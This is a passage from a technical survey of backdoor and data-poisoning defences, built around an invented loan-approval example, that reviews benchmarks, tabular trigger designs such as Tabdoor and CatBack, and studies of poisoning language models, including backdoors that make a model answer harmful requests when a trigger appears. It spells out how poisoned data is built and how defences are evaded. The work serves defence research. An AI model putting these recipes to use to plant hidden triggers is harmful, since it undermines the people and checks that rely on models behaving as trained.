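But A is unchanged and still responds to the trigger, so further training can quickly restore what the edit removed from B. Fu and Gao trained repaired adapters on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the attack success rate was back to between 91.7% and 100% for most of the repairs they tried, including Fine-Pruning, Li and Kim's newer method, *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), and NEEDLE, from *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026). LoRA-Patch realigns an adapter with its trusted base model. NEEDLE needs information about the trigger and is designed to avoid weakening the model's refusals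 of harmful requests.

A clean model also learned the backdoor from the same five examples, but it showed no backdoor until the second pass. The evidence that the repairs were shallow is therefore how quickly the backdoor returned. Fu and Gao propose removing six directions instead of one and filling the space with directions from a harmless adapter. With this repair, the attack success rate stayed at about 1% or less after one pass and reached 25% to 43% after two. All these tests give the attacker a second chance to poison the model. A lender would give the attacker the same chance if it repaired its model and then kept training it on rows from the same broker.

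Editing more of a model can make the repair worse. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* used a clean reference model to identify the most likely trigger word, then removed that word's direction from the first six layers. This cut the average attack success rate to 14%, and 14 of the 17 models met the paper's limits on both the backdoor and side effects. Removing the directions of the three most likely words instead gave a success rate of 30%, and clean accuracy fell to 61%.

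*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) plants a dummy backdoor with a trigger the defender knows, then trains the model to answer normally when that trigger appears, to try to remove the unknown backdoor as well. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that removing one backdoor can greatly weaken others that shift the model's activations in similar ways. The defender could also measure the dummy's attack success rate during the repair, though the unknown backdoor could outlast the dummy if the two work differently.

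## How defences are compared, and what the comparisons found

Most of the results described so far come from papers that propose a defence and choose the attacks, data and settings for testing it. Such results can conflict. For example, Fine-Pruning worked better than fine-tuning alone in Liu and colleagues' tests but worse in Li and colleagues'. To choose between defences, the lender needs tests that use the same attacks, data and settings for all of them.

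### The steps of a sound test

A tester should begin by specifying what the attacker and the defender know and can do. At the lender, the attacker might be a broker who can write 1,000 rows, including their labels, but can't influence training. The defender might have the whole table, control the training run, and have 300 records it has checked against the payment ledger.

These limits also apply to the choice of settings. ANP is a defence that prunes the neurons most sensitive to small disturbances. The benchmark examined in *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) chooses ANP's pruning threshold using the attack success rate on the test set, which a real defender can't measure. When Xu, Xu and Zhu chose the threshold without that information, ANP lowered a clean model's accuracy by 6.4 percentage points instead of 2.5.

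The tester then trains backdoored models on the poisoned table and clean models on the original one, using the same settings and several random seeds for each. The attack success rate on the clean models is the baseline, which is 40% at the lender. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) follows this practice and runs both kinds of model on the same triggered inputs. The backdoored models show whether the attack works without a defence. If it doesn't, a low success rate after applying the defence is not evidence that the defence works.

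The tester repeats this at several poison rates. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the rates should depend on what the attacker controls. Someone who slips examples into another company's data has to keep the rate low to avoid notice, while a dishonest contractor who trains the model can poison all of the data.

The tester applies each defence to every backdoored model and reports the attack success rate and clean accuracy before and after the defence. The tester also needs to test each defence on the clean models in the same way, because a real defender doesn't know whether their data are poisoned.

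Comparisons should also report running time and give every defence the same time limit. Fine-tuning on clean data for long enough removes any backdoor, because it eventually amounts to retraining the model. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* therefore limits fine-tuning to five passes through the data.

In the last step, an attacker who knows the defence designs new poison against it.

### A defence that halves accuracy

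The lender's poisoned model approves 95% of triggered defaulters and has a clean accuracy of 90.9%. Suppose the lender tries two repairs (the figures are again invented). After repair A, the model refuses most applicants. It approves only 7% of triggered defaulters, but it gets 9,090 of the 20,000 test loans right, half as many as before. After repair B, the model approves 42% of triggered defaulters and gets 18,100 loans right.

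Repair B has removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect, since even a model without a backdoor approves 40% of these defaulters. Repair A looks far better on attack success rate alone because its model approves few people of any kind. It turns away 10,700 of the 17,000 good borrowers.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, combine the two measurements in one score, the defence effectiveness rate:

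DER = [ max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔCA) + 1 ] / 2

ΔASR is the fall in attack success rate and ΔCA is the fall in clean accuracy, both as fractions of 1. Applying no defence gives a score of 0.5.

| Model | Attack success rate | Good borrowers refused | Clean accuracy | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no repair | 95% | about 600 | 90.9% | 0.50 |
| After repair A | 7% | 10,700 | 45.5% | 0.71 |
| After repair B | 42% | 680 | 90.5% | 0.76 |
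| Retrained on a clean table | 40% | 600 | 91.0% | 0.78 |
| Refuses everyone | 0% | 17,000 | 15.0% | 0.60 |

DER ranks the two repairs correctly, but only by a small margin. It weights a point of attack success the same as a point of accuracy, and it also gives repair A credit for lowering the attack success rate below the 40% of an unpoisoned model. The lender would learn more from seeing attack success and accuracy separately, with accuracy split between good and bad borrowers.

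Wu and colleagues also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model classifies correctly. This shows whether a defence has only replaced one wrong answer with another, which can happen when there are more than two classes. With two classes, a triggered defaulter whom the model doesn't label "repaid" must be labelled "defaulted", so robust accuracy is always 100% minus the attack success rate and adds no information.

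### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker looks for poison that violates a defence's assumptions and still plants the backdoor. Koh and colleagues did this against five filters, and Qi and colleagues did it against activation searches.

Disguising an attack often weakens it, so the tester must also measure the attack success rate without the defence. A disguised attack that gets past the defence but works on only 10% of triggered inputs does little harm. If the attacker can try several designs, the tester should judge the defence against the strongest one, because a real attacker would use it.

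About 58% of the papers Abad and colleagues reviewed consider an adaptive attacker (about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences), although they state in their introduction that researchers "almost never" test defences against such attackers. These figures don't show how hard the attackers tried. The people who propose a defence also run the adaptive test, and they have little incentive to break their own method.

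A defence without a certificate may withstand one adaptive attack, as decoupled training did in Huang and colleagues' test, and still fail against another.

Adaptive tests also can't replace simple ones. Abad and colleagues found that BadNets, a simple attack, still worked on 93.8% of triggered images in CIFAR-100 when the defence was Incompatibility Clustering, which searches the training data for poisoned groups. They recommend testing defences against easy attacks as well as the worst case.

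### What 183 papers tested

In a review published in November 2025, Abad and colleagues covered 181 defence papers from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. They added STRIP and Fine-Pruning because so many papers compare against them. For each paper, they recorded the data, models, attacks and measurements used, and what the defender needed.

More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Only about 20% were tested on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The review's conclusion gives 73% as the share that used *only* the two small datasets, which is probably a mistake, since most of the papers used three datasets.

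The attacks were also mostly old and easy to see. BadNets and blended triggers were the most common, and none of the five most common attacks is newer than 2021. Few papers tested clean-label attacks, and only nine of the 183 measured how well the attacks were hidden. Abad and colleagues point out that an attack can be hard to see in the image but obvious in the activations, or the reverse, so testing ten attacks that are all hidden in the same place adds little.

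About 65% of the papers at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences reported the attack success rate, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, reported clean accuracy. Some of the papers that left it out propose detectors, for which true and false positive rates matter more. If a paper proposes a repair and leaves out clean accuracy, readers would not see damage like that done by the lender's repair A. Most papers did not discuss how the defence affects a clean model, and only about 5% reported running time.

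Some testing practices have changed since the review. Zhu and colleagues tested their decoy branch against ten attacks, four of them clean-label, though their main results still come from CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. *Checkerboard* (2026), which presents a new clean-label attack, also uses CIFAR-10 as its main dataset because most existing defences support it. On that dataset, the attack still worked 97.6% of the time after Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) and 94.8% after the fine-tuning method FT-SAM.

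The review doesn't count the defences tested on tables. Images are the most common data type throughout, though text has received more attention since 2022. Abad and colleagues list 15 families of models, all neural networks, so there is no family for decision trees. The papers they reviewed include defences for graphs, recommender systems and malware classifiers. The malware work is probably closest to the lender's problem, because malware classifiers often use a row of measured features for each file.

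Simpler models have received less attention, but they can also be backdoored. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) planted backdoors in several types of classifier using handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. The attack success rate was at least 96.7% in every test. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 100% on the digits at all three poison rates.

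### The same defences on easy and hard images

Abad and colleagues also ran 16 defences themselves on MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K. They used four networks and five attacks: BadNets, blended triggers, WaNet (which warps the image slightly), AdvDoor (which uses an optimised disturbance as the trigger) and Narcissus (a clean-label attack). The poison rates were 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, plus runs without poison. The 2,798 completed runs in the main comparison took more than 170 days of computing time.

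PDB and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) did well against all the triggers that worked on MNIST. PDB, in which the defender plants a second backdoor, kept accuracy at about 99% and the attack success rate below 10%. NAD did nearly as well.

CIFAR-100 was harder. The four networks averaged about 80% accuracy without attack or defence. The table gives averages over networks and attacks for eight of the defences, including Trap and Replace, which confines the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender then replaces. AIBD, a 2025 defence, uses ideas from research on adversarial examples. Metasift searches a poisoned dataset for a clean subset.

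| Defence | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, 1% poison | Attack success rate, 1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | 71.6% | 64.8% | 36.7% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 64.5% | 33.2% |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3% | 55.2% | 18.1% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 40.2% | 24.6% |
| SCALE-UP | 62.4% | 63.2% | 62.4% |
| Spectral Signatures | 69.1% | 57.9% | 63.5% |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 12.3% | 22.7% |
| AIBD | 3.6% | 2.9% | 0.1% |

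AIBD had by far the lowest attack success rate, but its networks got 97% of ordinary images wrong. PDB and NAD had the best balance between blocking attacks and preserving accuracy on average, although their results varied widely between attacks. Against simple triggers such as a patch, both cut the attack success rate to 1% or less and kept accuracy between 60% and 70%. Narcissus was much harder to stop. Trap and Replace gave the most usable result against it, with an attack success rate of about 22% and an accuracy of about 53%.

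Metasift was the only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K. It kept accuracy at about 71% and cut the success rates of BadNets, blended triggers and WaNet to 0.7% or less, from about 81%, 88% and 54% without a defence. The clean-label attacks, AdvDoor and Narcissus, barely worked there even without a defence, so the result gives no evidence about how well Metasift stops such attacks. PDB did not finish within ten hours.

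NAD's accuracy on ImageNet-1K fell to 0.1%, the same as a network that predicts one class for every image. Its average attack success rate was 50% even on unpoisoned models, probably because about half of the networks always predicted the target class, which scores 100%, and the rest always predicted another class, which scores zero. For networks like these, the attack success rate doesn't show whether a backdoor is present.

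Metasift is not a safe choice either, since its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 12%. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its published code, which they concede probably underestimates several methods. Settings made for one dataset may be badly wrong for another, and a lender would have the same problem with defaults chosen for photographs.

Each defence's dependence on the dataset was measured as the mean distance between its attack success rate on each dataset and its average rate across all of them. Rates of 10%, 40% and 70%, for example, have an average of 40% and a mean distance from it of 20 points. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB had the lowest distances. However, a low distance doesn't show that a defence is useful, because one that ruined every model in the same way would have a distance of zero. On ImageNet-1K, Trap and Replace and I-BAU reduced accuracy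 to a small fraction of normal, and PDB produced no result.

Results from a single run can also be misleading. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 test ten times at a 0.5% poisoning rate, clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them. Results also depend on the network. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace cut the average attack success rate to about 7% for one convolutional network but only to about 51% for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

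### BackdoorBench

BackdoorBench reported more favourable results. Wu and colleagues tested 12 attacks against 16 defences on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, German traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. They used four networks and poison rates from 0.1% to 10%, and collected 11,492 results. At 5% poison on their main network, most defences weakened the backdoor without a large loss of accuracy.

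The choice of data explains much of the difference from Abad and colleagues' results. BackdoorBench uses images no larger than 64 by 64 pixels, and even at that size most defences did clearly worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three datasets. I-BAU, for example, did fairly well on CIFAR-10 at every poison rate against all but a few attacks, but it halved the accuracy of clean models in Abad and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100. In both studies, success on small, simple images was a poor guide to performance on harder data.

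Attacks also differ in how hard they are to remove. Most defences removed BadNets easily, while the equally old blended attack remained hard to remove on all four datasets. A defence paper that reports results only for BadNets therefore covers only the easiest attack.

Adding more poison can make a backdoor easier to remove. As the poison rate increased, the attack success rate after fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD or the repair step of Neural Cleanse first rose and then fell sharply. In a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 that Wu and colleagues examined, the network backdoored with 5% poison was 99% accurate on the clean images used for fine-tuning, so there was little error to correct and fine-tuning changed the network very little. At 10% poison, the network was only 92% accurate on those images, and fine-tuning changed it much more.

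ABL's results against the same attack changed even more sharply. At 5% poison, all 500 images it set aside as suspicious were clean, but at 10%, all 500 were poisoned. Testing at only one of these rates would have given a misleading picture of how well ABL works.

Filters such as Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures mostly showed the opposite pattern, because they missed more poisoned examples when there was more poison. Abad and colleagues conclude that robustness declines as the poison rate rises, but their figures are also mixed. On CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate after Spectral Signatures rose from 41% at 0.5% poison to 95% at 20%, while after PDB it fell from 34% to 21%.

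### What a defence costs a clean model

Researchers usually measure how much a defence lowers accuracy by testing a poisoned model before and after applying the defence. Xu and colleagues compared this drop with the drop in a clean model and found an error in BackdoorBench's settings that distorts some of the published figures.

Training normally takes large steps at first and smaller ones later, which makes the final network more accurate. For three of BackdoorBench's attacks (WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware), the settings schedule the first reduction in step size after 100 passes through the data, but training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 stops at 100. The steps never get smaller, so the networks end up less accurate than they should be. If the defender then fine-tunes such a network, its accuracy rises because fine-tuning finishes the training.

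To check this explanation, Xu and colleagues swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets. They repaired models trained in the same way but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant a working backdoor. The table shows the average change in these models' accuracy after fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD.

| Training recipe | Step size | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Never reduced (original setting) | +1.8 points |
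| WaNet | Reduced | −0.8 points |
| BadNets | Reduced (original setting) | −0.5 points |
| BadNets | Never reduced | +2.1 points |

The gain in accuracy depends on the training schedule, not on removing a backdoor. DER counts any gain in accuracy as zero, so the problem doesn't show up in the score. The error doesn't change how defences rank against one attack, since they all start from the same poisoned model, but it distorts comparisons between attacks. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose defences and found two whose claims of no lost accuracy depend on these under-trained networks.

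With the normal schedule for BadNets, fine-tuning cost a clean model 0.1 points of accuracy, NAD 0.3, Fine-Pruning 1.1 and I-BAU 5.7. I-BAU cost a poisoned model only 3.9 points. A defender who thinks that a model has a backdoor with probability p should expect a cost of

(1 − p) · c_clean + p · c_poisoned

If the lender estimates p at 5%, using I-BAU would lose 5.6 points on these figures, almost entirely because it harms clean models. Published comparisons usually report only the points lost at p = 1.

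ABL did the most harm, lowering accuracy by an average of 33 points for clean models and 9 points for poisoned ones. In a clean dataset, the low-loss images that ABL makes the network unlearn are just the easiest ones.

Abad and colleagues got a very different result on unpoisoned CIFAR-100, where networks trained with ABL were 79.9% accurate. That is almost the same as the average without a defence, so ABL's final step may have had no effect in those runs. The two studies used different data, networks and code, and we can't tell from either how ABL would affect a model trained on a clean table of loans.

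### A share of the data or a number of examples

Nearly all these tests set the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, which implies that an attacker needs more poisoned examples when the dataset is larger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this on language models and found that it did not hold.

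They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model's training set was more than 20 times the size of the smallest's. They also trained extra models of the two smaller sizes on half or double the usual amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and trained every combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

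Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured its success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. Text was already noticeably damaged when perplexity rose by 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest model trained on the usual amount of text.

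Other experiments gave similar results. Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw, although the attack needed more of them when many came in the same batch. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

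These attacks taught simple behaviours, and the largest model was small by current standards. The backdoors planted in the first stage of training did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Hubinger and colleagues found backdoors that survived such training, but they had planted them after the first stage.

The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor varies greatly from one task to another. *SilentCall* (2026) planted backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter model that uses software tools, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common from about 1,000. In some of the failed runs, almost half of the data was poisoned. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), an attack on a small add-on to a language model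 went from barely detectable with 15 poisoned examples to more than 90% success with 23. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed between 94.5% and 96.8%, so it did not reveal the backdoor.

A fixed percentage therefore lets the attacker poison very different numbers of images on different datasets. One per cent is 500 images in CIFAR-10 but more than 10,000 in ImageNet-1K. Abad and colleagues' lowest rate above zero, 0.5%, is more than 5,000 ImageNet images, so their tests don't cover an attacker who can add only 500. If a test changes the poison rate but keeps the dataset the same size, the share and the number of poisoned images rise together, so the test can't separate the two explanations.

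Percentages can also refer to different totals. The lender's 1,000 poisoned rows are 1% of the table and 1.2% of the rows labelled "repaid". If the attacker had labelled them "defaulted", they would be about 6% of that class. In CIFAR-100, a clean-label attacker who poisons every image of the target class has poisoned only 1% of the dataset. Class sizes may also affect how well an attack works. *RPP* (2026) reports attack success rates above 95% with only 0.3% poison when some classes were far larger than others.

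For many defences, the same number of poisoned rows is harder to find in a larger table. Suppose the lender's table grows to a million rows and still contains 1,000 poisoned ones. The detector that flags 90% of poisoned rows and 2% of clean ones would flag 900 poisoned rows and 19,980 clean ones. Only 4% of the flagged rows would be poisoned, down from almost a third. The condition that guarantees Spectral Signatures will work would require the average of the poisoned rows to lie about 72 standard deviations from that of the clean ones, up from 23.

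Souly and colleagues' result may not hold for decision trees. But the rule that predicts "repaid" when the trigger is present corrects about 1,000 training errors whether the table has 100,000 rows or a million, so extra clean rows may not protect the lender. The lender could test this by planting 10, 100 and 1,000 triggered rows in tables of both sizes and reporting both the number and percentage of triggered rows for each test.

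## Backdoors in tables and the defences tried against them

Researchers designed most of the defences described so far for images. In a table of loans, an attacker has different material for a trigger, so a defender has to look for different signs. In a few papers, researchers have planted backdoors in tables and then tried published defences against them.

### Triggers in rows and columns

Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Tabdoor*, describe several properties of tables that affect the design of a trigger. Columns hold different kinds of data, so $40,000 makes sense as an income but not as an age. In a greyscale image, every pixel has a value from 0 to 255, so the same bright value can serve as a trigger anywhere. The categories within a column are mutually exclusive. Software often stores a loan's purpose as a row of zeros with a single 1 under the chosen purpose, so a trigger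 that puts a 1 under two purposes creates an impossible record. The order of the columns carries no information, so a table has no equivalent of a small patch of neighbouring pixels. One important column can change a prediction by itself, which one pixel rarely does.

An out-of-range trigger uses a value that no honest row contains. Pleiter and colleagues set it a tenth of the column's range above the maximum:

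v = max + 0.1 · (max − min)

If the lender's loans run from $1,000 to $40,000, the trigger is a loan amount of $43,900. A model learns such a value easily, but anyone who sorts the column will find it, and an application form with a $40,000 limit will reject it. The method also doesn't work on a category such as loan purpose, which has no maximum.

An in-range trigger combines values that are each ordinary. Pleiter and colleagues used the most frequent value in each of three columns, and no row in their datasets had all three. The lender's attacker would need rarer values, because many honest borrowers probably ask for the most common amount, term and purpose together.

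| Version of the application | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | $5,000 | 36 months | Car |
| Out-of-range trigger | $43,900 | 36 months | Car |
| In-range trigger | $7,350 | 42 months | Home repairs |

Researchers have no agreed measure of how visible such changes are in a table. For images, they can measure how far the altered pixels are from the originals. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, propose four measures for tables: how far the row moves, how many columns change, how unusual the new row is in the data, and how much the change affects columns that normally vary little. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) adds three properties that people have to judge case by case: whether a column can change at all, whether the new value is possible, and whether columns that depend on each other still agree.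 Both papers deal with inputs altered to fool a finished model, but poisoned rows raise the same problem. The measures can also conflict. The out-of-range trigger above changes one column and the in-range trigger changes three, but the first is much easier to spot.

### Tabdoor

Pleiter and colleagues attacked TabNet, FT-Transformer and SAINT, three neural networks designed for tables, using three public datasets. CovType has 581,012 plots of land in seven classes of forest, HIGGS has 11 million simulated particle collisions in two classes, and Lending Club has 588,892 loans, classed as good or bad investments. The attacker knew the training data but not the model. The paper, published in revised form in 2026, also covers an attack on XGBoost, which uses gradient-boosted trees.

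When the trigger was an out-of-range value in one column, poisoning 3% of the rows brought the attack success rate close to 100% on every network, whichever column the attacker chose. Some columns needed far less poisoning. On HIGGS, about 20 poisoned rows (0.005%) were enough to backdoor FT-Transformer through one column, while 0.1% was too little through another. Columns with tightly clustered values tended to make better triggers than columns with evenly spread values.

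In-range triggers needed more poison, up to 3%, because the network must learn the combination of values rather than react to each one separately. Clean-label attacks needed two to three times as many poisoned rows as dirty-label ones. On CovType, TabNet learned a one-column trigger from 37 rows with false labels or about 121 rows with correct ones. SAINT resisted the clean-label attack on CovType best, with an attack success rate that never rose above 75%, even when every training row in the target class carried the trigger.

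One of the HIGGS results, a rate near 100% for the in-range trigger, overstates the backdoor's effect. Clean networks already assigned nearly 90% of rows with that trigger to the target class, so the backdoor can account for only about the last ten points.

The Lending Club experiment also fits an attacker with access to the platform's systems better than it fits a borrower. Its triggers used the loan's grade, sub-grade and interest rate, which the platform sets after assessing the borrower, so a borrower could not enter them on an application.

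### CatBack

Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, wanted a trigger that could use every column, including categories. The usual way to optimise a trigger is to follow gradients, which requires numbers that can change gradually. They therefore convert each category to a number based on how often it occurs:

r = (c_max − c) / (c_max − 1)

Here c is the category's count and c_max is the count of the most common category in that column. Suppose a table has 50 car loans, 50 loans for debt consolidation, 30 for home repairs and 20 for medical bills. Home repairs become 0.41 and medical bills 0.61. Car loans and debt consolidation both become 0, so the method adds 0.01 to one of them so that their values differ.

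The attacker then trains a model on the converted table and looks for a single list of changes, δ, to add to any row. If x̂ is the altered row, kept within each column's range, the attacker minimises the average of

−log f_t(x̂) + β‖x̂ − m‖₁ + λ‖x̂ − m‖₂²

over rows from other classes. The first term raises f_t, the model's probability for the target class. The other two pull the row towards m, which holds the most common value in each column. Finally, the attacker adds δ to randomly chosen rows, gives them the target label, and turns the numbers back into the nearest valid categories. The same δ produces different values in different rows, so the poisoned rows need not share an exact combination like the lender's $7,350 over 42 months.

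Tajalli and colleagues tested a backdoor attack on CovType, HIGGS and three smaller datasets: census records with income as the label, a bank's marketing calls, and card payments of which 0.2% are fraudulent. At a 1% poison rate, the attack success rate was above 90% for most combinations of dataset, model and target class, and clean accuracy hardly changed. Because XGBoost isn't differentiable, they optimised the trigger on TabNet and used it to poison XGBoost's training data, where it worked about as well.

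However, the search for δ pushes a clean model towards the target class, so some triggered rows would change class without any poisoning. The published success rates start at 1% poison and don't separate this effect from the backdoor's. On XGBoost, a simpler attack, a tabular version of BadNets, did at least as well as CatBack on all five datasets at 2% poison. It puts random valid values in about 8% of the columns. The in-range Tabdoor trigger matched both attacks on four datasets but worked on only 18.6% of the census rows.

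Tajalli and colleagues also uploaded poisoned tables to Vertex AI, Google's commercial machine-learning service, and let its AutoML system choose and train the models. With 2% poison, the attack worked on 97% to 100% of triggered rows across the five datasets. Clean accuracy was at most 0.4 points lower than without poison, and the service gave no warning. A lender that outsources training to such a service should therefore not expect it to check the table for poison.

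### Filtering the rows

Pleiter and colleagues tried Spectral Signatures on TabNet, using the 64 activations that feed its last layer. Their plots show clearly separate scores for poisoned and clean rows for most triggers. A good cut-off therefore existed, but a defender would have to find it without knowing which rows were poisoned. In one run, the method also separated a group of clean CovType rows from the rest of their class because those rows had unusually high elevations.

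The groups overlapped on HIGGS with the in-range trigger, whose values already made a clean model predict the target class. Training on such rows does little to separate their representations from those of honest rows of that class. An adaptive attacker could aim for this overlap by building a trigger from values typical of the target class.

CatBack's search moves rows in the same direction. Tajalli and colleagues tested Spectral Signatures against it, telling the defender the poison rate and deleting 1.5 times that share of rows, as in the original method. The defence still failed in more than 75% of cases. It succeeded mostly on the bank marketing data, the smallest dataset, where the trigger needed larger changes to work well and was therefore easier to detect.

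Filters that use only the columns did worse. Isolation Forest splits the data at random and flags rows that are separated from the others after few splits. On the census data, it flagged as many rows as had been poisoned, 520, but all of them were clean. Random guessing would have caught about ten poisoned rows. On CovType, it caught none of the 9,296 poisoned rows, while guessing would have caught about 186. This is probably because CatBack pulls rows towards the most common values, which makes poisoned rows look more ordinary than clean ones. DBSCAN, which flags rows outside any dense group, caught 94 of the 520 poisoned census rows but also flagged 56% of the clean ones.

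Isolation Forest can work very well against a different trigger. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) studied a table in which each row describes a Windows program by 2,351 features. Security companies collect such programs from public feeds and label them with several antivirus engines, so the attacker can submit harmless programs but can't choose the labels. The attacker adds the trigger to these harmless programs, and later to malware so that the model classifies it as harmless. When the attacker could alter any feature, an eight-feature trigger in 1% of the training data got more than 97% of previously detected malware past LightGBM, another gradient-boosted tree model.

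Severi and colleagues chose their triggers using SHAP, which estimates how much each column contributed to a prediction. For the simple triggers, they picked influential columns and chose a value for each one separately. For the blended trigger, they picked a column and value that pointed strongly towards "harmless", kept only the programs with that value, and repeated the choice among those. The whole combination therefore appears in real harmless programs.

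The defence tests limited the attacker to 17 features that it could change without breaking a program. The attacker poisoned 6,000 of the 300,000 harmless programs in the training set, and the defender searched only the 32 most important features. The table gives results for LightGBM with one of the simple triggers and with the blended one. HDBSCAN is a clustering method related to DBSCAN.

| Filter | Simple trigger: poisoned programs removed | Harmless programs removed | Blended trigger: poisoned programs removed | Harmless programs removed |
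|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN | 3,372 | 93,430 | 1,607 | 115,282 |
| Spectral Signatures on the columns | 961 | 44,999 | 328 | 45,000 |
| Isolation Forest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 204 | 8,927 |

Isolation Forest removed all the programs poisoned with the simple trigger, and the attack success rate fell from 44% to less than 1%. With the blended trigger, it removed 3.4% of the poisoned programs and 3.0% of all harmless ones, which is little better than chance. But the blended trigger was also less effective, working on only 17% of malware even without a defence. Spectral Signatures did about as well as chance against the simple trigger, which supports Tran and colleagues' finding that the method needs a network's activations.

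The choice of columns mattered as much as the choice of filter. When Isolation Forest searched all 2,351 columns, it found only about 1% of the poison. Searching the important columns works if the attacker uses them too, and Severi and colleagues assume the defender knows that the attacker does. But Pleiter and colleagues found that an attacker who can write false labels can plant a backdoor through unimportant columns as well.

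A follow-up paper, *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), presents a defence that groups rows by density in a chosen set of important columns, then scores the groups repeatedly to isolate suspicious ones. It requires neither a trusted set nor a neural network. It cut attack success by up to 90% on malware and network traffic, at poison rates of up to 5%. The defence assumes that all the poison is in rows labelled harmless. The lender could make a similar assumption, because an attacker who wants bad loans approved will put the poison in rows labelled "repaid".

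### Searching the finished model

Pleiter and colleagues also tried to recover triggers by brute force. They took one column at a time, set it to each possible value (including values slightly out of range) in all the test rows, and recorded how often the model predicted each class. A value that makes the model predict the same class for nearly every row might be a trigger.

Clean models can also have values that strongly push them towards one class. On CovType, very high elevations made a clean network predict one particular class, just as the trigger made a backdoored network predict the target class. The backdoored network also assigned every row to a third class when the elevation was near 500, although nobody had planted that behaviour. The search for the trigger worked better when it was in a less important column, slope, because no ordinary slope value had such a strong effect.

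A search through single columns can miss a trigger that needs two. On Lending Club, changing only one of the two trigger columns did not fully activate the backdoor. In a clean network, changing the sub-grade alone made the model assign more than 90% of loans to one class, so a defender would probably have mistaken that normal effect for the trigger. Searching all pairs or triples of columns would find triggers that use more columns, but also many more normal effects like this one.

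Tajalli and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and Beatrix against CatBack and report that both missed every backdoor. Neither method could have found one in most of their models, because four of their five datasets have two classes, and with two classes the anomaly score is always 0.6745. They interpret the scores near 0.67 as a sign that the backdoored models look normal. They don't mention that the formula forces this value, but a simple calculation from their published scores shows it.

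| Test | Score forced by two classes | Scores of the 12 backdoored two-class models |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.6745 | 11 between 0.664 and 0.675; one at 0.370 |
| Beatrix, as a logarithm | ln 0.6745 = −0.3938 | 11 at −0.3938 or −0.3939; one at −9.2103 |

The clean two-class models scored between 0.673 and 0.686 on Neural Cleanse, almost the same as the backdoored models. The small deviations and the score of 0.370 suggest that the code differs slightly from the formula. The value −9.2103 is the logarithm of 0.0001, which looks like a minimum set in the code. None of these 24 scores is evidence that CatBack is stealthy.

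Only the CovType scores, from three networks and seven classes, are a fair test of the methods. Backdoored networks scored at most 1.5 on Neural Cleanse, which has a threshold of 2, and at most 1.1 on Beatrix, which has a threshold of 7.4, so both methods failed on CovType. Two of the Neural Cleanse scores were below 0.005. The smallest of seven masks cannot score that low, because at least three others are always as close to the median or closer. Those scores presumably belong to the target class's mask, which must have been about average in size.

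For two classes, Pleiter and colleagues recommend Xiang and colleagues' transferability test. Neither *Tabdoor* nor *CatBack* includes it among the defences tested.

### Fine-Pruning and retraining

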